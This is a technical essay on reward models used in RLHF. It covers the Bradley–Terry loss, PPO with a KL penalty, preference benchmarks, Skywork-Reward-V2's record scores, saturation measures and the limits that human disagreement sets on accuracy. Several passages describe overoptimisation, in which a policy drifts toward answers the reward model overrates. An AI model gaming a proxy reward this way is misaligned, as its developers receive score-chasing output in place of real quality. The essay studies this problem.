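# Is reward modelling a solved problem? What saturated benchmarks show about reward models used in RLHF

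## Reward models, preference benchmarks and the claim that the problem is solved

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt, and the score is meant to track how good people would judge the answer to be. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model to write answers that score well. Researchers test reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of answer pairs with one answer in each pair marked as better. In July 2025 a fairly small open model scored 97.8% on the oldest of these benchmarks, and a researcher who works on reward models asked in print whether the problem was now essentially solved.

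### From comparisons to a score

The recipe that most later work follows comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI researchers turned the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The team fitted a reward model to these pairs, then trained the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so anything the assistant learned about people's preferences at that stage came through the reward model.

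The reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced. The new layer outputs one number after the last word of the answer, whereas the original turned the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word.

Fitting that number to comparisons requires some link between scores and choices. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is

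$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

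For example, if someone asks how to sleep better and the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 82%, or odds of roughly 4.5 to 1. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.70 if the labeller chose the second. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong change its parameters most, because the size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap equals the probability the model assigned to the answer the labeller rejected, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

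The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Because the overall level is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores before the final stage so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. Adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change the loss either, so this training doesn't determine whether an answer scoring 2.0 on a cooking question is better than one scoring 1.0 on a tax question.

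The size of the gap between two answers' scores on the same prompt does carry information, though, because it is the logarithm of the predicted odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. If 82 out of 100 labellers prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.5; if 55 do, it is lowest at about 0.2. A well-fitted reward model therefore estimates how evenly labellers are split as well as which answer most of them prefer.

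### Selecting and training with the score

The simplest use is best-of-N. A language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, writes $N$ answers to the same prompt. The reward model scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i,\; i=1,\dots,N} r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but requires generating $N$ times as much text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers, as Meta did for its Llama models.

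Training the policy directly is more involved. The common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the words in better-than-expected answers more likely and the words in worse ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. Then the loop repeats with the changed policy. The quantity to maximise, leaving aside an optional term that preserves ordinary text prediction, is the average over the policy's answers of

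$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability assigned by the fine-tuned model from which training began. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from that model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalised.

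Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty for drift to guard against overoptimisation, the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds that the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. There is little reason to trust the reward model's scores on text far from its training data.

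The penalty is often quite weak. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with $\beta = 0.05$, which deducts only about 0.12 points from the score of an answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was at the start. The gap in the sleep example was 1.5. If training reached the optimum of the expression above, each answer's probability would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A gap of 1.5 would then multiply the odds between the two answers by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, while a gap of 0.1 would multiply them by only about 7. Real runs stop far short of this optimum, but the size of the score gap still matters a great deal under PPO. It doesn't matter under best-of-N, where only the ranking decides which answer survives.

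RLHF is now one of several methods used to train a language model after pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. Reward models are still used mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and judgment. For these, Lambert calls the score "at best a proxy objective".

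### Pairwise accuracy

Until 2024, researchers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark built to test reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). Its core set has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, covering chat, trick instructions, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. They tried to build pairs with a checkable reason for preferring the chosen answer, such as a bug in the rejected program. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher.

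Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher, and guessing gives 50%. Lambert and colleagues held that a good reward model should always pick an answer that is verifiably better, so the goal on their benchmark is 100%. Later benchmarks changed the prompts, the answers and sometimes the number of candidates, but the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most still use accuracy as the metric.

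Accuracy keeps the sign of the score gap and throws away its size:

| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Predicted preference for chosen | Loss | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% | 0.20 | correct |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 50.2% | 0.69 | correct |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 49.8% | 0.70 | wrong |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 18% | 1.70 | wrong |

The two middle rows describe practically the same prediction, a coin toss, but accuracy counts one as correct and the other as wrong. It also counts a narrowly correct judgment the same as a confident correct one, and a narrow miss the same as a confident error. This is the right way to score a model used to pick the better of two answers, but it leaves out the size of the score difference, which affects how strongly PPO pushes the policy.

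RewardBench 2 partly remedies this with Ties, one of its six subsets, which uses prompts that have several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Part of the Ties score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. The aim is to avoid training that pushes a policy towards always saying "red". Ties has only 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, although it makes up a sixth of the final score. The other five subsets measure only accuracy.

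### How the question arose

On 3 July 2025, Zhilin Wang, lead author of the HelpSteer2 preference dataset, came across a new technical report from the company Skywork AI. In a blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025), he recalled wondering whether reward modelling was now "an essentially solved problem", like sentiment classification (deciding whether, say, a film review is favourable) or dialogue state tracking (keeping a record of what a user has asked for in a conversation). These were once busy research areas, but hardly anyone needs to work on them today.

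The report was *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Its flagship, an experimental model with 8 billion parameters, came first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks it was tested on. It scored 96.0% on RM-Bench, where Wang put the previous best at 86%. Liu and colleagues used the standard Bradley–Terry loss and no written reasoning, but changed the training data. They started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation by human annotators and language models working together. Earlier open reward models had typically trained on fewer than 100,000 pairs.

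According to Wang, the best earlier result on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning questions, came from a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that wrote thousands of words of reasoning for each judgment. By his own measurement, the Skywork model did slightly better with about as much computation as it takes to write a single word. He wrote that if the model was as good as its scores, there was no need to train another one and everyone should simply use it.

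He then explained why he did not believe this. Skywork had not released the training data, so outsiders could not check it for overlap with the benchmarks, and a small experiment Wang ran on JudgeBench suggested some fitting to that test's format. Wang also found it hard to see how one model could far outperform others on every benchmark when Liu and colleagues' own analysis showed that results on different benchmarks were often weakly correlated. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and a benchmark of human votes was just 0.03.

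That last point is weaker than it looks. Malik and colleagues computed correlations among several of the same benchmarks for 17 reward models of their own, and found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the human votes. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues compared leading open models, whose scores are close together, while Malik and colleagues chose theirs to span a wide range of scores. The benchmarks rank models of similar strength differently, but a model that is much better overall could still score higher on all of them. A broad gain is therefore suspicious mainly in combination with the hidden data.

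Wang's remaining objection was that the paper, as he read it, included no test of training a policy with the new reward model. The current version includes one. Liu and colleagues started with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Training it against an older, larger Skywork reward model raised the average to 34.4, while training it against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model instead raised it to 40.9. The ordering was the same for a second policy, from the Qwen family. This is real evidence that the new models are useful, but it covers only the standard 8-billion-parameter release. The comparison does not include the experimental model with the record scores, which prompted Wang's question.

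Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that the challenge of modelling nuanced and sometimes conflicting preferences "remains largely unresolved".

### The argument for "solved"

Wang asked his question in a sentence and did not lay out the reasoning that would justify a yes. To get from a table of benchmark scores to "nobody needs to work on this any more", one needs at least these premises:

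1. The leading scores are near the attainable maximum, the highest score that a perfect predictor could expect given errors and disagreement in the labels.
2. The scores reflect a general ability to judge answers.
3. The benchmark pairs represent what reward models must judge in use.
4. Accuracy on pairs is what optimisation needs.

How good a score of 97.8% is depends on what a perfect judge of answers would score, which the leaderboard doesn't show. If a perfect judge would score 99.5%, the model disagrees with the labels more than four times as often as it should. If 4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score 96%, and a score of 97.8% would suggest that the model had learned to reproduce some of the mistakes in the labels.

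The test items are public, so a high accuracy score may not reflect a general ability to judge answers. The model's training data may have contained the items, close copies of them, or many pairs with the same telltale features, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether it did.

RewardBench may also be unrepresentative of the comparisons a reward model has to make in training. A hundred of its chat pairs compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker early chatbot. In RLHF, a reward model has to rank several answers from a single policy, and these are often alike in style and quality. Under PPO the policy also changes during training, while a fixed benchmark stays the same. The recipe from Ouyang and colleagues allows developers to collect fresh comparisons on the current best policy and train a new reward model on them, as many times as the budget permits.

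The arithmetic above gives some reason to doubt that accuracy is what optimisation needs, since PPO responds to score gaps that accuracy doesn't measure. Malik and colleagues, who built an accuracy benchmark themselves, concluded that high accuracy is a prerequisite for good RLHF training but "not sufficient".

### What "solved" could mean

How many of the premises one needs depends on what one is claiming, and people use "solved" for at least three different things.

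Saturation can mean that a benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) cites a definition from Akhtar and colleagues, under which a benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have reached an empirical ceiling. They measure saturation as $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap among the top models (five of them, in practice) divided by the gap's standard error. Values of 0.9 and above count as very high saturation, which corresponds to a gap smaller than about a third of its standard error. A benchmark can meet this definition even if its leading models are all mediocre in the same way. This is plausible for reward models. Before their own release, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were directly or indirectly built on the same base model or had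 trained on highly similar data.

"Solved" can also mean that reward models are good enough for ordinary use, such as filtering training data, choosing the best of a handful of answers, or a short PPO run with a sensible penalty. Sentiment classification is solved in this sense, because few people think the mistakes classifiers still make are worth a research programme. This claim depends much more on general ability and representative tests than on the last few points of accuracy, and it also depends on the alternatives and their cost. Wang's remark that everyone should just use the Skywork model was a claim of this kind, so a trial with actual policies tests it more directly than another leaderboard does.

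In the most demanding sense, "solved" means that one can optimise a policy hard against the reward model without harm. The comparison with sentiment classification fails here because people who write film reviews don't usually revise them over and over to raise a classifier's score. RLHF repeatedly adjusts a policy towards whatever answers score well, including any kind that the reward model overrates. Lambert regards some degree of overoptimisation as inevitable when the target is a learned score. A benchmark of fixed pairs can't show whether a reward model would hold up under this optimisation, because the benchmark's answers come from models that weren't optimised against that reward model.

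## How close reward models are to the top of each benchmark

Liu and colleagues report seven scores for the experimental Skywork model, from a low of 79.8% to a high of 97.8% on RewardBench. The benchmarks differ in where their prompts come from, who or what decided the right answer, and how many answers the reward model chooses between, so being 5 points short of 100 means something different on each one.

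### What each benchmark contains

RewardBench has four sections: 358 pairs in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard (trick questions and near misses), 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues took most of the material from existing datasets. The mathematics pairs match a reference solution with a language model's faulty attempt, and in many of the safety pairs the better answer is a refusal. Each section counts for a quarter of the final score whatever its size, and mathematics and code count equally within Reasoning. One mistake therefore lowers the final score by about 0.07 points in Chat and about 0.013 points on a coding pair. Scores from the 2024 paper aren't directly comparable with later ones, because they also included several older preference datasets at half weight.

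About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots. Outside the Ties subset, the reward model sees one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues settled the labels differently in each subset:

- Factuality (475 prompts): two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate.
- Precise Instruction Following (160): a program checked constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".
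- Math (183): majority voting picked out candidate right and wrong answers, and the team then checked every item by hand.
- Safety (450): GPT-4o graded answers against written criteria, followed by a manual check.
- Focus (495): the wrong answers came from a model that had received a slightly altered prompt.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores correct answers above subtly wrong ones, regardless of style. Its pairs of answers cover chat, mathematics, code and safety, and the two answers may differ by only a few words that introduce a factual mistake. Each comparison comes at three levels of difficulty, and the final score is the average over the levels. At the normal level both answers have the same style, and at the hard level the wrong answer is better presented.

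RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday task, divided into helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated the answers against principles written for each prompt, and people then checked the data. The reward model compares pairs of answers in one part of the benchmark and picks the best answer from a longer list in another.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) consists of two tests. PPE Preference has about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. PPE Correctness reuses five existing tests with known answers, which cover mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and instruction following. It has 32 model-written answers to each prompt.

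JudgeBench also relies on known answers. It was designed for language models acting as judges, but each item pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so it works for reward models too. Nearly all the scores that Liu and colleagues list are consistent with a total of 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

### The best published scores

The table compares the experimental Skywork model with the best result from any system outside the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Most of the figures come from Liu and colleagues, but those for Skill-RM and OpenRS come from a comparison in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026). Both of these systems use a language model to judge answers against explicit criteria. The "judge ensemble" combines the verdicts of all the language models that Liu and colleagues used to label their training data.

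| Benchmark | Guessing | Skywork 8B, experimental | Best system outside the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 97.8 | 95.1 (INF-ORM, 70B) |
| RM-Bench | 50 | 96.0 | 91.5 (Skill-RM) |
| RMB | 50 on pairs | 89.3 | 82.6 (judge ensemble) |
| PPE Correctness | 50 on pairs | 87.2 | 89.6 (judge ensemble) |
| RewardBench 2 | 25 | 86.5 | 85.0 (Skill-RM); 86.0 with extra material |
| JudgeBench | 50 | 83.4 | 87.8 (judge ensemble); 93.1 (OpenRS, customised set-up) |
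| PPE Preference | 50 | 79.8 | 75.7 (judge ensemble) |

The July 2025 model still leads on five of the seven benchmarks. The other two, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, are the ones where every answer is either right or wrong, so it helps to be able to solve the problem.

Chen and colleagues attribute the 93.1 for OpenRS to a customised evaluation set-up. Skill-RM's JudgeBench score rose from 82.1 to 89.7 when they gave it the material that OpenRS uses for each question. Judging with question-specific help is easier than judging from only a prompt and an answer, as an ordinary reward model does, so the 93.1 isn't evidence that an ordinary reward model could do as well.

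The averaging method also changes the ranking on JudgeBench. Liu and colleagues weight the four categories equally, which puts OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, ahead of the Skywork model by 86.2 to 83.4. If every pair is weighted equally instead, the pair counts above give Skywork about 81.7 and o3-mini about 80.9. This probably explains why Zhilin Wang found the Skywork model slightly ahead.

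### How the number of answers changes a score

Scores on RewardBench 2 run on a different scale from the others. Suppose a reward model prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 95% of the time. Against three wrong answers it has to win three comparisons, and if its errors are independent the chance of that is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

The model is exactly as good as before, but its score has dropped by 9 points.

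Independence can't be quite right, though. A model that guesses wins each comparison half the time, and the same calculation would give it 12.5%, when it actually gets 25%. The three comparisons are linked because they all involve the same right answer. If the model scores that answer too low, it will tend to lose to everything. Extending the Bradley–Terry formula to four answers allows for this. If the right answer leads each wrong one by the same gap, a pairwise accuracy of $p$ becomes

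$$\frac{p}{p + 3(1-p)}$$

This gives 25% for a guesser and 86.4% for the model with 95% pairwise accuracy. Whatever the pattern of errors, that model's result is between 85%, if every lost comparison falls on a different prompt, and 95%, if the losses are concentrated on the same prompts.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, tested a new kind of reward model on RMB with different numbers of candidates. On helpfulness, it picked the best answer 80.0% of the time from two candidates and 68.2% from three. Independent errors would give 64.0% for three candidates, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives 66.7%. On harmlessness, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 62.5%, where the two formulas predict 55.5% and 59.3%. Adding a third candidate therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points on both halves of the benchmark, less than either formula predicts.

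Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, and they attribute this to more challenging data. Part of the drop may come from the format. INF-ORM, the best open model before Skywork-Reward-V2, went from 95.1 to 76.5. If it had to pick one correct answer over three wrong ones, its original score would fall to about 86 even if the questions were no harder. Format could therefore account for as much as half of the drop, or less if the model's errors cluster on the same questions. Harder questions would account for the rest.

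The experimental Skywork model's 86.5 on RewardBench 2 converts back to a pairwise accuracy of up to about 95%, which is fairly close to 97.8%. Even its 67.8% on Precise Instruction Following, its worst subset, converts to roughly 87% on pairs.

Pairwise benchmarks make reward models look closer to perfect than they would in best-of-N selection, which is a harder task. With one right answer among 16, a reward model with 97.8% pairwise accuracy would pick it only about 72% of the time if its errors were independent, or 75% under a Bradley–Terry model.

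### What raised Skywork's scores

Liu and colleagues attribute Skywork-Reward-V2's results to its data: 40 million preference pairs, collected from more than 40 public sources and cleaned in two stages.

The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran in a loop of eight rounds. Fewer than 20 annotators, working over roughly nine months, verified a "gold" set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models, and they followed guidelines that a language model had drafted for each pair, but the final judgment had to be their own. Each round then went as follows:

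1. Train a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled.
2. Test it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, fetch similar pairs from the unverified pool. A pair that the reward model got wrong brings in eight. A pair it got right with probability $p$ brings in $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a confident correct judgment at 90% brings in just one.
4. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt.

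The effect is to spend most of the labelling effort where the current reward model is weak.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage model or the language-model judges. For the experimental model, they also trained on pairs from the 14 million discards, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. This raised the average over the seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, so the record scores depend partly on data the team had first discarded. Annotators who checked samples agreed with 92% of the swapped labels and 86% of the kept ones.

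Ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, tell us something about which parts of this mattered. On an early version of the dataset, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was:

| Treatment of the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
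| Filtering with human guidance, plus swapped pairs | 83.0 |

Human judgment therefore seems to matter most, but how much it helps depends on the guidelines and tools annotators have. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points. Those with the drafted guidelines improved it by 1.1, and those who could also use search engines and language models improved it by 3.2. The amount of data mattered much less. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, already beat the previous best 70-billion-parameter model.

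The choice of starting model evidently matters a lot, even between models of about the same size, and none of these ablations explains why. Trained on the same 26 million curated pairs, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 85.8, while one built on Qwen3 8B averages 79.3. On RM-Bench the difference is 10 points.

Liu and colleagues also measure success by the average score on the benchmarks. The annotators gave priority to pairs with a clear, objective answer. Liu and colleagues note that the benchmark pairs they looked at also have a strong preference signal, and suggest this may be why clean data helped so much. If they are right, some of the gain comes from training on pairs like those in the benchmarks, and the gain could be smaller on comparisons where the preference is less clear.

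### Three meanings of saturation

When people call a benchmark saturated, they may mean that models have no room left to improve on it, that it can no longer rank models, or that its scores give no new information. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A benchmark's remaining room for improvement is easiest to judge when the highest possible score is known. Chen and colleagues had Skill-RM choose among ten answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The highest possible score was 97.9%, because none of the ten answers was right for the remaining problems. Skill-RM scored 97.8% and the plain language model it was built on scored 97.7%, so there was almost no room for improvement.

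The highest achievable score on a preference benchmark is rarely known, but the best score on RewardBench is at most 2.2 points below it. Some categories were nearly saturated early. In Lambert and colleagues' 2024 results, one model scored 99.4% on Chat, while the best Chat Hard score among the leading models was 76.8%. On RewardBench 2, the experimental Skywork model scores 99.2% on Focus and 97.3% on Safety.

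Reward models have room to improve elsewhere, because other systems have already scored higher. Malik and colleagues measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 89.8% on the Math subset of RewardBench 2, where the Skywork model scored 83.1%. On the coding part of JudgeBench, o3-mini scored 100% and the Skywork model scored 85.7%.

The power to rank models depends on sampling error. A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

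$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 97.8% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs means about 66 errors and a standard error of 0.27 points. The benchmark's section weights make the error count approximate and raise the standard error to about 0.3. The standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork release scored 96.4%, or roughly 107 errors. Even if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores is nearly three times its standard error, so RewardBench can still distinguish them. It distinguished the previous leaders less well. Four of them scored between 94.3% and 95.1%, a spread of about 24 pairs, and the 0.8-point difference between the highest and lowest has a standard error of 0.6 or 0.7 points.

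Some benchmarks with more headroom rank models less reliably. The same calculation gives the Skywork model's RewardBench 2 score a standard error of about 1 point, mostly because Ties, Precise Instruction Following and Math are small subsets that each count for a sixth of the total. The model's 1.5-point lead over Skill-RM on that benchmark could easily be luck. On JudgeBench the standard error is about 2 points, because one coding pair moves the final score by 0.6 points. PPE Preference has the lowest top score, but its standard error is about 0.3 points because it has 16,000 votes.

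All these figures leave out variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on three similar sets of pairs, and the models' average scores differed by up to 0.6 points.

The $e^{-R^2}$ measure from Akhtar and colleagues, described earlier, bases saturation on a benchmark's power to rank models. With simple standard errors like these, it is practically zero for RewardBench, because the first and fifth models in Liu and colleagues' results are 3.4 points apart, or about seven standard errors. Even for the five leaders before the Skywork release, it is only about 0.02, far below the 0.9 that counts as very high saturation. Stanford University AIMS's database entry *RewardBench* nevertheless lists the benchmark as saturated. That is reasonable as a description of its headroom, but the benchmark can still separate a clearly better model from the rest.

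Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring above 90% on RewardBench did not consistently do better on other benchmarks than those scoring around 80%. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4% on RewardBench and a respectable 76.7% on RewardBench 2, but only 52.3% on PPE Preference and 53.4% on RMB, which is barely better than guessing. Starling-RM-34B scores 80.8% on RewardBench, yet it beats QRM-Gemma-2-27B by more than 10 points on PPE Preference and by almost 19 on RMB.

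A model's score can also rise because it improves at one narrow skill. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on mathematics alone. Its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs rose from 86.6% to 96.4%, while accuracy on the safety pairs fell from 71.9% to 68.9%.

Within the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the larger models beat the smaller ones on almost every benchmark. But RewardBench scores no longer reliably predict which of two good models would do better on a different test.

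Liu and colleagues noted that most benchmark labels are synthetic or automatic, and compared five models with human judgments on a private set of pairs. Their standard 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model agreed with people most often, 81.2% of the time. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed with people less often than GPT-4o did (71.0% versus 74.3%), even though it scores higher than GPT-4o on RewardBench (90.3% versus 86.7%).

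## What the highest possible score is when people disagree

The experimental Skywork model scores 97.8% on RewardBench and 79.8% on PPE Preference. Most RewardBench labels record which answer is correct, while each PPE Preference label records which answer one website visitor preferred. People often prefer different answers, so no reward model could predict every vote, and 79.8% may be closer to the highest possible score than it appears.

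### The best possible accuracy

Suppose that a share $q$ of people prefer the first of two answers, and that the label comes from one person picked at random. A reward model that scores the first answer higher matches the label with probability $q$, and one that scores the second higher matches it with probability $1-q$. The best policy is to side with the majority, so the attainable maximum over a whole benchmark is

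$$M = \text{average of } \max(q,\, 1-q)$$

If people split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, a perfect reward model would score 95% on the clear pairs and 60% on the contested ones, or 77.5% overall.

Two random annotators would agree less often than that. The probability that both pick the first answer or both pick the second is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 90.5% on the clear pairs and 52% on the contested ones, or about 71% overall. A reward model can therefore match people's labels more often than people match each other, even if the test has no faults. This is because the model can pick the majority's preferred answer every time, while each annotator is sometimes in the minority.

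The agreement rate still limits what the maximum can be. If $A$ is the average rate at which two annotators agree, then

$$A \;\le\; M \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The highest possible score equals $A$, its lower limit, if people are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. It reaches its upper limit if every pair has the same split. In the example above, the limits are 71% and 83%, so the agreement rate alone leaves a fairly wide range for the highest possible score.

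### Older test sets and Chatbot Arena votes

Lambert and colleagues estimate that annotator disagreement limits accuracy to 60–70% on older preference test sets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and OpenAI's summary comparisons. That was one reason they built RewardBench. If those figures are agreement rates, the ceiling under the formula could be as high as 72–82%. The best model in their results averaged 75.3% on four older test sets, although they name only two of those four sets when giving the 60–70% estimate.

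Model scores can also level off below the highest possible score. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on the Anthropic data. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, which measures how well scores separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Adding four simple features, including the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. These results don't contradict a 70% limit on pairwise accuracy, which is a different measure, but human disagreement can't have been what kept the models below 0.74.

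Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) collected 16,038 votes from 6,120 people for PPE Preference, with prompts in more than 121 languages. They write that having this many votes reduces the noise from individual labels. That is true of averages, such as a ranking of the 20 chatbots in the data, and they also test whether reward models reproduce that ranking. More votes also make a reward model's pairwise accuracy score more precise, but they don't raise the highest possible score, because each individual vote is still just as hard to predict.

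They also leave out votes for a tie when they compute accuracy, which removes some of the closest comparisons and probably raises the maximum score. But they chose strong chatbots that had already been through RLHF, expecting reward models to find the chatbots' answers harder to tell apart. If people find those answers harder to tell apart too, the maximum falls, and a low score could come from the reward model's mistakes or from disagreement between people.

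Each pair has only one vote, so the data can't show how often voters agree. If 79.8% were exactly the maximum, two people voting on the same pair would agree between 68% and 80% of the time. A rate above 80% would mean there is definitely room for improvement. A rate below 68% would mean the Skywork model had scored higher than a perfect predictor would on average, which would suggest that its training data included some of the votes.

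Agreement rates from other projects don't settle what the highest possible score is. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which would put the maximum between 73% and 84%. For *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) took 800 pairs of answers from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant. In some pairs, the user had picked one of the two answers. In the others, the user had asked for a new answer, which Hong and colleagues counted as a preference for the new one. Ten annotators picked the user's preferred answer 82.7% of the time on average. The best judge model that Hong and colleagues trained did so 76.9% of the time, and the best general-purpose language model 65.3%.

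The annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, which is all an ordinary reward model is given. The highest possible score on those pairs is therefore at least 82.7%. If users would disagree with each other as often as the annotators disagreed with the users, the highest possible score is at most about 90%.

The same range on PPE Preference would leave the Skywork model between 3 and 11 points short of the maximum. But agreement there could well be lower, because Hong and colleagues kept only pairs that had passed human review. The model's 79.8% is probably within about ten points of the maximum and may already have reached it. A second vote on a thousand of the pairs would measure agreement to within about 3 points. Several votes on each pair would be better still, because they would show how the splits vary from pair to pair.

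### Benchmarks with checkable answers

Benchmark designers can avoid most of this uncertainty by choosing questions on which people shouldn't disagree. Lambert and colleagues used bugs and factual errors. Frick and colleagues built PPE Correctness on the assumption that experts would always prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Malik and colleagues took the same approach in RewardBench 2 because they considered human votes too subjective a target.

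This required them to throw a good deal away:

- **Factuality:** They discarded roughly 30% of items because the two language models checking the answers disagreed.
- **Precise Instruction Following:** They dropped constraints that tend to ruin an answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They saw no obvious way to decide whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint beats a good one that ignores it.
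- **Safety:** They left out several categories on which developers disagree about what a model should do, including subjective matters and underspecified requests.

The filtering brings the highest possible score close to 100%, apart from any remaining label errors. But discarding items on which two language models disagree removes difficult questions as well as those with no clear answer. Reward models now mostly judge qualities that no program can check, and the remaining items are less representative of that work. A score of 97.8% on checkable pairs is weak evidence that a reward model can tell how much detail a reader wants, or how blunt to be about a bad business plan.

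### Several right answers

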